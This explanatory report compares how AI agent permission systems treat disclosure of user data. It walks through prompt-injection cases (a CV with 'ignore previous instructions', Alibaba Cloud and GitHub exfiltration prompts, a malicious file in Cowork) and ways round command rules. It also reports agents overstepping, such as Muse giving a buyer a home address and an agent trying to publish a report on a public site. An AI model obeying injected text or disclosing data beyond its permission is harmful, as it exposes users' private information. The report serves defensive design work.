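# Information disclosure as a separate class of action in AI agent permission systems

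## What does an agent permission system control?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web browser, an email service or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). People use agents to write software, answer email and fill in forms, and these jobs require access to the files, accounts and messages involved. A permission system is the set of rules and software that checks each step an agent proposes and then allows it, blocks it or asks the user to decide.

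Many permission systems, especially those in coding agents, classify actions by the tool used or by the side effect, meaning the change an action makes to files, settings, accounts or the outside world. These systems tend to allow reading without approval. For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs a built-in set of read-only commands without a permission prompt, according to the company's documentation. But an agent can do harm without changing anything, such as by sending a private document to the wrong person. Designers therefore have to choose whether to treat sending information out as a class of action with its own rules, and whether a person, a fixed rule or another model should decide each case.

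### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, turns that text into action. The software around the model sends it a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a short structured text naming a tool and its arguments, such as a request to run a command that prints a file. If the model returns a tool call, the software runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

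The model never accesses files directly. It makes tool calls, which software runs, and a permission system acts before each call is run. The system can allow the call, block it, or ask, which means that the agent stops and the user sees a permission prompt. In Claude Code, a typical prompt shows the command, such as one that runs a project's tests, and offers yes, no, or yes with no further questions about commands of that form. The last option creates a standing rule. Claude Code also has a mode in which an automatic reviewer, itself a model, approves or blocks steps in place of the user.

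When rules conflict, Claude Code applies the first one that matches. It checks blocking rules first, then rules that require user approval, then rules that allow an action, so a narrow exception cannot override a broad ban. Ordinary software enforces these rules, so a rule that blocks the email tool holds even if the model tries to use it, whereas a prompt instruction never to email strangers only affects what the model tries to do.

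Teaching slides from UT Austin reduce the design of a permission system to two questions, what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Neither question is about who may learn what information, although limits on network access affect this.

### Sandboxes and prompt injection

A sandbox is the usual way to limit which files and network addresses an agent can reach. The operating system enforces the limits while a command runs, regardless of how the command looked beforehand, so the software can run sandboxed commands without asking the user for permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox has to limit both files and network access. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's influence could send out the user's SSH keys, the files that log a developer in to other machines, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and regain network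 access. Sandboxes often cover only some of what an agent does. The one Anthropic describes for Claude Code covers shell commands, while the agent's own file and web tools run outside it, under the permission rules. A network limit based on addresses also doesn't restrict what the agent sends to an allowed address. If an airline's website is on the list, the agent can send it a passport number or a copy of the user's whole inbox.

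Attackers can influence an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads to make it act for someone other than its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. This can work because the model predicts the next piece of text from the recruiter's instructions and the CV together, and nothing inside it firmly separates instructions from other text. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent such attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a public contest, all 13 models tested were vulnerable to some attacks. Newer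 models resist far better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 5: no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, and a 2.0 percent success rate after 15 attempts on a more general test from the security firm Gray Swan. That rate is low, but an agent that regularly reads strangers' emails and web pages gives attackers many attempts.

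### Access, use and disclosure

A disclosure is a step that makes information available to a recipient who had not previously received it through this agent. The recipient may be a person, a company, a service or the public. A proper description of a disclosure includes the data, the person the data is about, the recipient and the purpose, because changing any one of these can make a routine disclosure harmful. Airlines receive passport numbers for check-in every day, but a hotel-review site doesn't need them, and a traveller might well object if the airline wanted the number for marketing. The person the data is about may not be the person instructing the agent. For example, a parent who checks in the whole family discloses other people's passport numbers.

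*Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a December 2026 case that has all four parts. A developer was making ordinary queries through the cloud company's command-line tool when some of them returned a 7,153-byte block of English text written for his AI agent. The text told the agent to send back the computer's login name, the developer's email address from his code commits, his public IP address, the address of the project's code repository and the instructions the agent was working under. The developer already dealt with the recipient, so a list of trusted recipients might not have helped. The problem was the purpose of the request. Alibaba Cloud described the text as a countermeasure against automated abuse, but the developer noted that his queries needed none of the information requested. He sent nothing, there is no evidence that any other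 agent did, and the company has promised to stop returning such prompts. An agent that complied would have read some settings and made a network request, without necessarily changing anything on the developer's machine.

Disclosure is also distinct from the steps that usually precede it. An agent accesses data when it opens a scan of a passport, uses the data when it works out the user's age from the date of birth, and discloses data when it sends the passport number to the airline. Permission for one step need not extend to the next. Zhou and Zhang (2026) make this point in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* with an assistant that writes a report from approved records and delivers it to a named person. Reading the records, passing them to an outside processing service, sharing the draft with a reviewer and delivering the result each need separate authority.

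Zhou and Zhang also describe how a permission can lose its details between the user's approval and the agent's action. A user permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but issues the agent a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service accepts the credential as valid and would also deliver to Bob. Revoking the agent's access afterwards stops later reads but does not recall what a recipient already has, whereas a user with a backup can often restore a deleted file.

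American health-privacy law separates the terms in much the same way. Section 160.103 of title 45, part of the rules under HIPAA, the 1996 health insurance act, defines "use" and "disclosure" separately. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), disclosure covers releasing, transferring or giving access to information "outside the entity holding the information". Use, as reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, covers sharing, examining or analysing identifiable health information within an entity that maintains it. A nurse who discusses a patient's chart with a colleague on the ward is therefore using the information, but would be disclosing it if she had the same conversation with the patient's employer.

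The legal definition counts giving access as disclosure, whether or not anybody looks. This applies well to agents, since an agent that makes a private folder public has disclosed its contents. HIPAA's boundary applies less well, because it is drawn around an organisation and sharing inside it counts as use. A personal agent has no such boundary, so sending a file to a colleague is disclosure, as it would be with any other recipient.

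### The company that runs the model

With most agents, the model's provider receives information before any airline does, because the model usually runs on the provider's servers and can work only with text that reaches it there. In Bolin's worked example, the model calls for a command that prints a file. Codex runs the command on the user's own machine, then sends the file's contents to the server in the next request. It resends them with each later request as part of the conversation, until the conversation grows so long that a compressed version replaces it. Reading a passport scan can therefore disclose it to the provider even if the agent never opens a web page. A model running on the user's own hardware avoids this, and Codex lets users choose a different server.

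Claude Code also runs locally and sends prompts and model outputs over the network. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company keeps business customers' data for 30 days by default, though some organisations can choose to have it keep none. It keeps consumers' data for 30 days, or for five years if they let Anthropic use the data to improve its models.

Information does not always stay with the provider. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports an experiment by the security firm Dragos, which sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. The researchers planted unique web addresses and decoy login credentials in the prompts and watched for anyone using them. Third parties opened the addresses and tried the credentials. Dragos reports evidence of compromised providers, and of firms on marketplaces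 for model capacity looking at customers' prompts without authorization. The experiment shows that such leaks happen, but not how often a given user should expect one.

The provider counts as a recipient, but the user accepts it once, when choosing the product, and it then receives nearly everything the agent reads. With a permission prompt at each read, the user would have to approve the same company hundreds of times in an afternoon. Contracts, retention settings and the choice of model are better ways to control that flow. The rest of this report focuses on the other recipients: the airline, the website where the agent looks something up, the colleague copied on an email, the general public, and whoever wrote an injected instruction.

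### Checking in for a flight

Suppose a user tells an agent to check them in for tomorrow's flight. The agent can search the user's inbox, open files on their computer, including a passport scan, and use a browser. Airlines' requirements differ, but leaving the model's provider aside, the job might go like this.

| Step | Changes something? | Discloses something? |
|---|---|---|
| Search the inbox for the booking email and read the booking reference | No | No |
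| Enter the reference and surname on the airline's site to open the booking | No | Yes, to the airline |
| Open the passport scan and read the date of birth and passport number | No | No |
| Work out the user's age, to see whether a seat with an age limit is open to them | No | No |
| Type the passport number and destination into an outside site that lists entry rules | No | Yes, to the site's owner |
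| Submit the date of birth and passport number in the airline's check-in form | Yes, the booking | Yes, to the airline |
| Save the boarding pass to a folder | Yes, a new file | No |
| Email the boarding pass to a friend on the same trip | Yes, a sent message | Yes, to the friend |
| Move the booking email to an archive folder | Yes, the inbox | No |

Sorting these steps by side effect gives odd results. Saving the boarding pass and archiving the email both change something, so a cautious system might stop for each, although neither discloses anything and the user could undo either in seconds. Looking up the entry rules sends a passport number to a company with no part in the flight, yet it seems no different from reading a web page. The agent could probably have found the same rules by entering a nationality instead. Zhou and Zhang discuss this sort of choice, where two plans can both finish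 a task but one exposes much more, and where checking only whether a plan needs its permissions will never turn up the better plan.

Opening the booking is a very mild disclosure, since the airline issued the reference and learns almost nothing from getting it back. It still counts because an agent can seldom tell what a recipient already knows, but few users would want to be asked about it. The check-in form is a harder case because pressing the button both changes the booking and sends the passport number. A user who asked for check-in has presumably agreed to both, at least if the airline requires the number. It is less clear whether they have also agreed to fill in the optional box for a mobile number.

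Some answers in the table depend on facts outside the step itself. Saving the boarding pass discloses nothing if the folder is private, but it makes the pass available to the user's whole office if the folder syncs to a drive they can all open. The inbox search exposes the model to mail from strangers, even though it looks like the most harmless step. If one of those messages contains an injected instruction to forward a password-reset email, the agent can do so with the same tool it uses to send the friend a boarding pass.

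## Which agents already ask before sending data?

Deployed agents would stop at different steps of that check-in. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex mostly decide whether to ask based on the tool, command or network address involved. Browser agents often fill in other people's forms, and their rules mention the data itself. Anthropic and OpenAI revise these rules often, so a description of one month's version may not match the next.

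### Claude Code's manual mode

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve steps, and no second model reviews them. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, as of 25 May 2026, sorts tools into three types. Reading and searching files needs no approval. Shell commands need approval, and answering "don't ask again" permanently allows that command in that project. File changes also need approval, but the same answer lasts only until the session ends.

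Anthropic's permission system doesn't treat sending information as a separate type of action. Manual mode asks before using many tools that send something, but only because Anthropic has marked those tools one by one. Anthropic's *Tools reference* of 21 September 2026 lists which built-in tools need permission. Fetching a web page, searching the web and publishing a file as a page on claude.ai all need it. Reading a file in the working directory doesn't, and neither does SendMessage, which passes text to another agent or to another of the user's own sessions. The requirement depends only on the tool, so a web search for Lisbon's weather is treated the same as one that contains a client's name and diagnosis.

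When Claude Code wants to fetch a page, the user can approve the whole domain, and Claude Code saves that approval for later sessions in the same code repository. It then compares the rule with only the host name in each new address, according to Anthropic's documentation of 31 October 2026. Suppose the user approves the entry-rules site from the check-in example for a harmless lookup by nationality. A later request to the same site with the passport number in the address matches the same rule and runs without a prompt. The rule syntax can't match the rest of the address, so a user who wants to check it has to write a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before each tool call.

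The domain rule also covers only the web-fetch tool. If the user has allowed shell commands in general, the agent can reach any address with curl or wget, small programs that make web requests. A shell rule that restricts curl to one site is unreliable because it matches the text of the command, and the agent can write the same request in many ways. Anthropic's examples include an option placed before the address, a short link that redirects, and an address stored in a variable. A rule that blocks curl outright also fails if the agent calls the program by its full path.

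Anthropic therefore recommends pairing these rules with the sandbox when a restriction has to hold. The sandbox's list of allowed hosts applies to every shell command and any programs it starts. In manual mode, a sandboxed request to an unlisted host triggers a prompt for that host. But approving a domain for web fetches also adds it to the sandbox's list, so a user who lets the agent read a site also lets its scripts send data there.

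In manual mode, Claude Code prompts before a few reads that change nothing but could disclose sensitive information. One is reading a file from a shared network folder on Windows, which can send the user's login credentials to the computer that hosts the folder. Since version 2.1.292, Claude Code prompts before this read even if the user has a rule allowing all reads. Another is running ps, a command that lists running programs, with options that would print environment variables, where developers often keep passwords.

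Fewer people now see manual mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that an automatic reviewer would soon take over most approvals on several plans. Anthropic had found that users accept 93 percent of manual prompts anyway. By 24 November, according to Anthropic, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Manual mode is still the starting mode for organisations with Anthropic's HIPAA configuration and for scripted runs, in which Claude Code denies any step that needs approval unless the developer has set up another way to approve it.

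### Codex

Codex relies more on its sandbox than on rules about commands. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of 26 May 2026, Codex on a user's own machine can by default read files, edit them and run commands in the project folder without asking, but those commands can't use the network. It asks before editing files elsewhere or making a network connection. OpenAI calls this policy "on-request". A user can instead choose "untrusted", which makes Codex ask before running any command outside a trusted set, or "never", which stops it from asking at all.

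This default guards against disclosure better than command rules without a sandbox, because it doesn't depend on how the agent words the command. If a project's test script contains an upload that nobody noticed, the upload can't go through until someone grants network access. But the user is asked to approve a network connection, and has to work out from the command what data it would send.

Many coding tasks do need the network, for example to download a software library, and protection then depends on settings that are easy to overlook. If a user turns on network access and changes nothing else, commands can reach any public or private address. A separate feature, the network proxy, limits them to a list of domains, but OpenAI leaves it off by default. Once on, it blocks every outside destination the user hasn't allowed, and rules that block a domain override rules that allow it. OpenAI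 applies a stricter policy to its own staff's use of Codex. It allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

By default, web search in Codex uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI gives prompt injection as the reason. This also means that a page's owner doesn't receive a request from the agent, although OpenAI still receives the search.

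The cloud version of Codex runs on OpenAI's servers, and a developer sets its internet access once for each project environment. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, as of 9 May 2026, access is off by default while the agent works. A developer can allow every domain, a chosen list, or a preset list of about 70 domains that programmers commonly use. The developer can also restrict requests to the HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are meant for fetching data rather than sending it.

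OpenAI illustrates the danger with a user who asks Codex to fix a bug reported on GitHub. The report contains an instruction to run a short command, supposedly to reproduce the error. The command sends the latest commit to an outside server with POST, an HTTP method for submitting data. Restricting which methods Codex can use would stop this command, but an attacker could put the same text in the address of a GET request. A list of allowed domains would stop both versions unless the attacker's server is on it, and the preset list includes github.com, where anyone can open an account and receive what others post.

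Codex cloud has one control that doesn't depend on who would receive the data. Developers can store passwords and other secrets for the setup scripts, which run with internet access. OpenAI removes those secrets before the agent starts, so an injected instruction can't make the agent send them.

### OpenAI's guidance for computer use

OpenAI also lets developers build their own agents that operate a browser or a desktop. The model proposes clicks and typing, and the developer's software carries them out. OpenAI's earlier browser agent, Operator, asked for confirmation before critical actions, according to the *Operator System Card*. The current guidance for developers, *Computer use*, goes much further on data. Its definitions and lists were in place by 4 June 2026 and were still there on 5 December.

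The guidance defines transmission as "any step that shares user data with a third party". That includes messages, forms, posts, uploads, document sharing and changes to who has access. Typing sensitive data into a form also counts, even before submitting it, and so does opening a web address that contains sensitive data.

Code on a web page can read text as soon as it is entered in a field and send it to the site's server, which is how some sites save drafts or suggest addresses. So a permission prompt shown only when the agent clicks submit may come too late. Opening a web address also sends the server the page name and any search terms in the address, so the server has that data before the page loads. Under this definition, typing the passport number into the entry-rules site is a transmission.

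OpenAI's list of sensitive data includes contact details, legal and medical information, browsing history and logs, government identifiers, biometrics, financial information, passwords, one-time codes, API keys and precise location. The version that OpenAI suggests for the agent's instructions adds personal and professional details, and photos or files about a person.

OpenAI sorts actions by how much the user must be involved.

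| What the user must do | Actions |
|---|---|
| Take over from the agent | The last step of changing a password; getting past a safety barrier such as a browser's HTTPS warning, or past a paywall |
| Confirm just before the action | Deleting data; changing account permissions, sharing settings or lasting access; solving CAPTCHAs; installing or running newly downloaded software; sending, posting or submitting something to a third party on the user's behalf; changing notification subscriptions; financial transactions; changing system settings; medical-care actions |
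| Approve in the original request | Logging in to a site the user asked for; accepting browser permission prompts; passing age checks; accepting a site's "are you sure?" warnings; uploading, moving or renaming files; entering code the model wrote; transmitting sensitive data for a use the user specifically approved |

The agent must ask right before taking any action in the last row unless the original request clearly approves it. Only the user's own words count as approval, not text in an email, a web page or a document, even one the user supplied.

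The consent also has to be narrow and specific. A user who says "Check me in for tomorrow's flight" hasn't mentioned any data, so on a strict reading the agent should ask before typing the passport number, even on the airline's own site. If the user adds "and give the airline my passport number if it asks", they have approved that use in advance. The agent would still have to ask before submitting the form, because that action is in the middle row. OpenAI allows one confirmation to cover several imminent and well-defined actions, so an agent that still needs approval for the number can ask for both at once.

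When an agent asks about sensitive data, it must state what it will share, who will receive it and why. It must also explain the risk. These requirements cover three of the four parts of a disclosure, leaving out the person the data is about. That matters when a parent checks in the whole family, since the parent may answer differently for "your passport number" and "your daughter's passport number".

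Under a separate rule on timing, the agent should generally finish as much safe work as it can and ask only when the next action carries the risk. For sensitive data, that means asking before typing any of it.

All of this is guidance that developers have to turn into working checks. OpenAI tells them to apply the rules in their own software and warns that instructions to the model don't replace those checks. On 27 November 2026, OpenAI recommended that its model GPT-6 Astra operate the browser by writing short programs instead of requesting clicks one at a time, which makes the checks harder to build. A single program can type into several forms, so a check that runs only once, before the program starts, could miss a disclosure inside it. OpenAI addresses this by putting the checks into the functions the program must call to type, click or open a page.

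One of OpenAI's sample programs applies a strict check of this kind to a model filling in a visitor badge form. Before each action, the developer's code confirms that the browser is on the right page, that the field is the name field, and that the text is exactly "Mira", and it refuses anything else. This fixed rule covers both the data and its destination, and it needs no judgement from a model or a user.

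### Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome is Anthropic's agent for the Chrome browser. As of 2 August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. Under "Manually approve", the agent proposes a plan that names the websites it will use. Once the user accepts the plan, the agent works within it but stops again for sensitive actions or for a site that isn't in the plan. Under "Automatically approve", an automatic check reviews each action. Under "Skip all approvals", the agent doesn't pause and nothing checks its actions.

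The plan shows the user which sites are involved, but it doesn't have to list the data that each site will get. Under a separate rule, the agent must ask before it enters potentially sensitive information into a page, downloads a file or grants an authorization, even if the user has chosen to always allow actions on that site. So a user who always allows actions on an airline's site can still be asked before the agent enters a passport number. Anthropic's guide doesn't define "potentially sensitive", whereas OpenAI gives its developers a long list.

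The guide also has two lists that apply in every mode. Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings, to grant authorizations, and to input potentially sensitive information into websites. And Anthropic prohibits these actions whatever the user permits:

- buying things or moving money in other ways
- opening new accounts
- handling sensitive data from credit cards or IDs
- downloading from sources that aren't trusted
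- deleting anything permanently, for example by emptying the trash
- advising on investments or finances
- placing trades
- changing system files
- following instructions that arrive in emails or on web pages

The lists don't fit the rest of the guide very well. Anthropic states that entering potentially sensitive information requires the user's permission "regardless of your permission mode", but also that under "Skip all approvals" Claude "doesn't pause to ask". These statements can't both hold when Claude enters a passport number on a form, unless the user gave permission in the original request. The model may have learned to ask even when the software around it doesn't force a pause, or Anthropic may have kept an older list when it changed the modes. A cautious user would assume that nothing will stop the agent from entering sensitive information in that mode.

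Read literally, Claude in Chrome's ban on handling "sensitive" ID data prevents it from typing a passport number into an airline's form even with the user's consent, so it couldn't finish some international check-ins. Perhaps Anthropic means something narrower by "sensitive". If not, this is the strictest disclosure rule in any of these products, and it applies regardless of who receives the data.

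### Can tool annotations express disclosure?

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to services such as calendars and code repositories. A tool's provider can attach annotations that describe how the tool behaves, and the agent's software can use them to decide when to ask for permission. If annotations could mark disclosures, any agent that uses MCP could have rules about disclosures.

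The project's blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes four such hints. The read-only hint indicates whether a tool changes anything, and the destructive hint indicates whether a change destroys something or only adds to it. The idempotent hint marks tools that an agent can safely call twice. The open-world hint indicates whether a tool deals with outside entities or stays within a closed domain. By default, a tool with no annotations counts as one that makes destructive changes, isn't safe to repeat and deals with outside entities.

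Only the open-world hint comes close to covering disclosure. Suppose the entry-rules site offered its lookup as an MCP tool. Its developer would correctly mark it read-only, because it changes nothing, and open-world, because it contacts an outside service. The post suggests that software might skip the confirmation for a trusted read-only tool. For an open-world tool, it suggests checking the output for untrusted content and flagging that the call crosses a trust boundary. An agent that followed only the first suggestion would send the passport number without asking. An agent that followed both would know that the call left the system, but not what data it contained.

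The open-world hint can also miss disclosures inside an organisation. The meaning of "external" depends on where the tool runs, and may cover only what is outside the corporate network. A tool that shares a salary spreadsheet with every employee could then count as closed-world.

Combining hints works somewhat better. The post mentions a rule that would block open-world tools in any session that has accessed private data. In the check-in example, the agent has already opened the passport scan, so the rule would block the entry-rules lookup. It would also block the airline's check-in form if that were an open-world tool. The existing hints don't mark which tools read private data either, so the agent's software would have to get that information from another source.

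Several proposals would fill these gaps. One, with co-authors from GitHub and OpenAI, would add annotations for trust and sensitivity. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes another, which would mark tools that access private data and tools that can send data outside. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol interest group on annotations still had six separate proposals to consider. A hint that a tool can send data outside would still describe the tool, not the particular call. An email tool would have the same hint whether the message contained a lunch invitation or a passport scan.

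A more basic limit of hints is that a dishonest developer can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The standard therefore requires agents to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted source, and the post recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee. Many tools also have no hints, and in March 2026 no agent software showed hints to users in approval prompts.

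The products that do act on annotations respond mainly to those about side effects. Codex always requires approval for a tool marked destructive, even if it is also marked read-only, and OpenAI describes no equivalent for a tool that sends data out. Claude Code recognises a non-standard mark, defined by Anthropic, for tools that need the user's involvement. In manual and auto mode, it prompts on each call to a tool with this mark, even if the user has a rule allowing the tool. A developer could put the mark on a tool that shares documents, but other agents can't be expected to respond to it.

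### How the products compare

| Product and date of its documentation | Unit of approval | Is the data considered? | Is the recipient considered? | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual mode (October 2026) | Tool, command or web domain | No, apart from special cases such as reads that could send credentials | As a domain for web fetches; for shell commands, reliably only with the sandbox | Asks before most commands, file changes and web requests; no longer the usual starting mode |
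| Codex on the user's machine (May 2026) | A step beyond the sandbox | No | As a domain, if the user turns on the network proxy | Network off; asks before a command uses it |
| Codex cloud (May 2026) | Internet setting for each environment | No, but OpenAI removes stored secrets before the agent starts | As a domain | Internet off while the agent works |
| Agents built on OpenAI's computer-use guidance (December 2026) | The individual action, or a group of imminent ones | Yes | Yes, and the confirmation must name it | Depends on the checks the developer builds |
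| Claude in Chrome (August 2026) | Plan, website or action | Yes, if potentially sensitive | As a website | The user picks one of three modes |
| MCP tool annotations (March 2026) | The tool | No | Only as inside or outside a closed domain | Assumes the worst, though not all software follows this |

The claim that permission systems ignore disclosure still fits the fixed rules of the two coding agents fairly well. Those rules can depend on the recipient, identified roughly by domain, but almost never on the data being sent. The claim is wrong about the browser agents, and it is out of date for Claude Code's usual starting mode because the automatic reviewer blocks sensitive details from being sent to a recipient the user hasn't authorised.

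The rules about data are harder to enforce, however. Ordinary software can compare a domain with a list, but it can apply a rule about sensitive information only if something first recognises the information as sensitive. The visitor-badge program avoids this problem because its developer knew the one permitted value in advance. Software can also detect a passport number by its format, but a sentence about a colleague's divorce has no fixed format, so a person or a model has to decide whether it is sensitive.

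## Why do checks on writes and commands miss leaks?

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, handle the sale. Muse accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address. Within a day, the buyer, whom Robb had never heard of, turned up outside his house late at night, and Muse sent a message from Robb's account confirming that he was there. The Associated Press reported the episode in October, in an article that the news site KSL published as *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*.

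Muse already had a check on outgoing data. At launch, Meta (2026) described a second agent, Sentinel, which runs on the same cloud machine and has to approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). SiliconANGLE adds that it tries to match whatever leaves the machine with a policy that already authorises it. Robb had supplied such a policy by choosing "always allow" when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile and putting his pickup address in a template for replies to buyers. He still thought Muse would check with him before giving out the address or accepting an offer.

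Ordinary checks probably wouldn't have stopped the message. Robb had already given Muse permission to write on Marketplace. A list of allowed domains would have had to include Facebook, where Muse could reach the buyer. A prompt just before sending, which OpenAI recommends for browser agents, would have worked if it had named both the address and the buyer. A separate permission for disclosures wouldn't have helped if Robb had answered "always allow" to that too. He needed a narrower permission, perhaps one that let Muse share the address only after he had accepted an offer himself. Meta told Axios that users can limit a permission to one task or transaction, so something close to this may have been available.

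### What the checks look at

Letting an agent freely read files on the user's own disk is reasonable, but reading a web page means sending a request. Simon Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that any tool able to make a web request can pass information to whoever receives it, even if the tool only loads an image. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, he describes a case from July 2026 in which a researcher got Claude's page-reading tool to leak a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. Because the tool only read pages, a check for changes would not have caught the leak.

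Command rules have a different weakness, since one allowed program, such as curl, can send data to any number of recipients. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Five percent of users allowed every command. Another 43 percent allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, because a Python script can do most of what a shell can. A developer who allowed Python for running tests also allowed Python scripts to upload data, unless a sandbox prevented it. Auto mode now ignores such broad rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

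Even approval of one exact command can be too broad. Developers use `git push` to upload their work to a shared code repository. The upload is routine if the repository is private and belongs to their team, but the same command may publish the company's code if the repository is public. The command's text doesn't necessarily show which it is, because visibility is a setting on the hosting site. Anthropic's automatic reviewer now looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted before a push goes ahead.

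An agent can change the recipient partway through a job. In an incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. This was sensible from the agent's side, since the task was to put the report where people could read it and the public site would accept the file. The automatic reviewer blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. A rule that allowed "uploading the report" would have covered both destinations.

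Some leaks take two steps, each acceptable on its own. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a recruiting coordinator asks an agent to send an update on a job candidate, using information from Gmail and Google Docs. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, opens the candidate's background check record and includes details from it in a message to the hiring manager. The coordinator is entitled to read the record, and the hiring manager is the right person to get an update. A permission system that examines each tool call separately would approve both. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about agents in general: data can leak at any step, so privacy rules have to cover the whole run, not only its final output.

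### Mistakes, excess initiative and attacks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives several reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. One is that the agent makes a mistake, such as treating a shared resource as its own. Muse seems to have made a mistake when it suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum for another item he was selling. Meta acknowledged the error.

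Excess initiative is harder to spot, because the agent understands the goal and is trying to reach it. The public upload is one example. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent prepared to post a script on GitHub's public snippet service to get help debugging it. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic also lists a fourth cause, a model pursuing its own goals, but wrote that it didn't see this in practice.

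With prompt injection, an attacker chooses which data to leak and who receives it. The attack can succeed when an agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate with the outside. Each of these is ordinary and useful, and removing any one of them prevents the theft. An email assistant usually has all three, because the inbox contains private information and messages from anyone who knows the address, and the assistant can send replies. Willison's example of a single tool with all three is GitHub's MCP server, which could read bug reports from strangers, read private repositories and publish proposed changes.

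Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes state or communicates externally

If a job requires all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. Meta suggests that an email assistant could comply by reading only mail from trusted senders, by working in a test environment with no real private data, or by sending mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

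By this rule, the keyboard sale needed supervision because Muse was reading messages from strangers, had Robb's address, and could reply. Sentinel was presumably meant to provide that supervision, but a check that accepts standing permissions allows anything they cover. The buyer also wasn't an attacker, and Meta says that following the rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges.

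Injection can also defeat a check on recipients if the check identifies them too broadly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such a flaw in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Cowork's network limits allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which it needs to run. An outside security firm showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network check let the data through because the domain was approved. Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain means allowing everything anyone can do there, and it changed the software to reject requests that carry someone else's credentials.

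People disagree about how much injection still matters for the newest models. Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. The success rate was 5.83 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's own automatic reviewer. The attackers had tuned their attempts against an older Claude model, so attacks designed for the new ones might do better. Willison wrote that he would like to believe the result but wants more independent confirmation. If the result holds up, a growing share of leaks will come from agents that nobody has attacked.

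### How often do agents overshare without an attacker?

To measure this, Guo and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks across 11 simulated applications, including email, documents and calendars. For each task they listed the protected facts, the person each fact was about and the recipients who shouldn't get it. They also checked that the agent could finish the task without disclosing any protected fact. They had a model judge whether disclosing each fact was acceptable from three points of view, one strict about privacy, one pragmatic and one largely unconcerned, and counted the fact as protected only if the model objected from all three. Another check compared the disclosure with the text of a privacy policy or law.

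Every agent leaked information, in anywhere from 32.5 percent of tasks for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework. When the researchers ran each task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points. The same model's leak rate could differ by more than 10 points between frameworks.

These numbers don't tell us how often agents leak in normal use. The researchers deliberately rewrote the instructions to invite oversharing, for example by asking for a message that would make sense without any other documents. No instruction asked for protected information, but the wording put pressure on the agent to include more. Models also did most of the judging of what was improper, and real users might be more relaxed about some of it. The comparison between kinds of data is probably more useful than the overall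 rates:

| Kind of information | Average leakage rate |
|---|---|
| Personal preferences | 84.7% |
| Booking details | 76.5% |
| US Social Security numbers | 29.4% |
| Credit-card information | 17.1% |

Agents were best at protecting data with a fixed format, such as card numbers, which ordinary software can also detect. A filter for card numbers would therefore add the least protection for the kinds of data that agents leak most.

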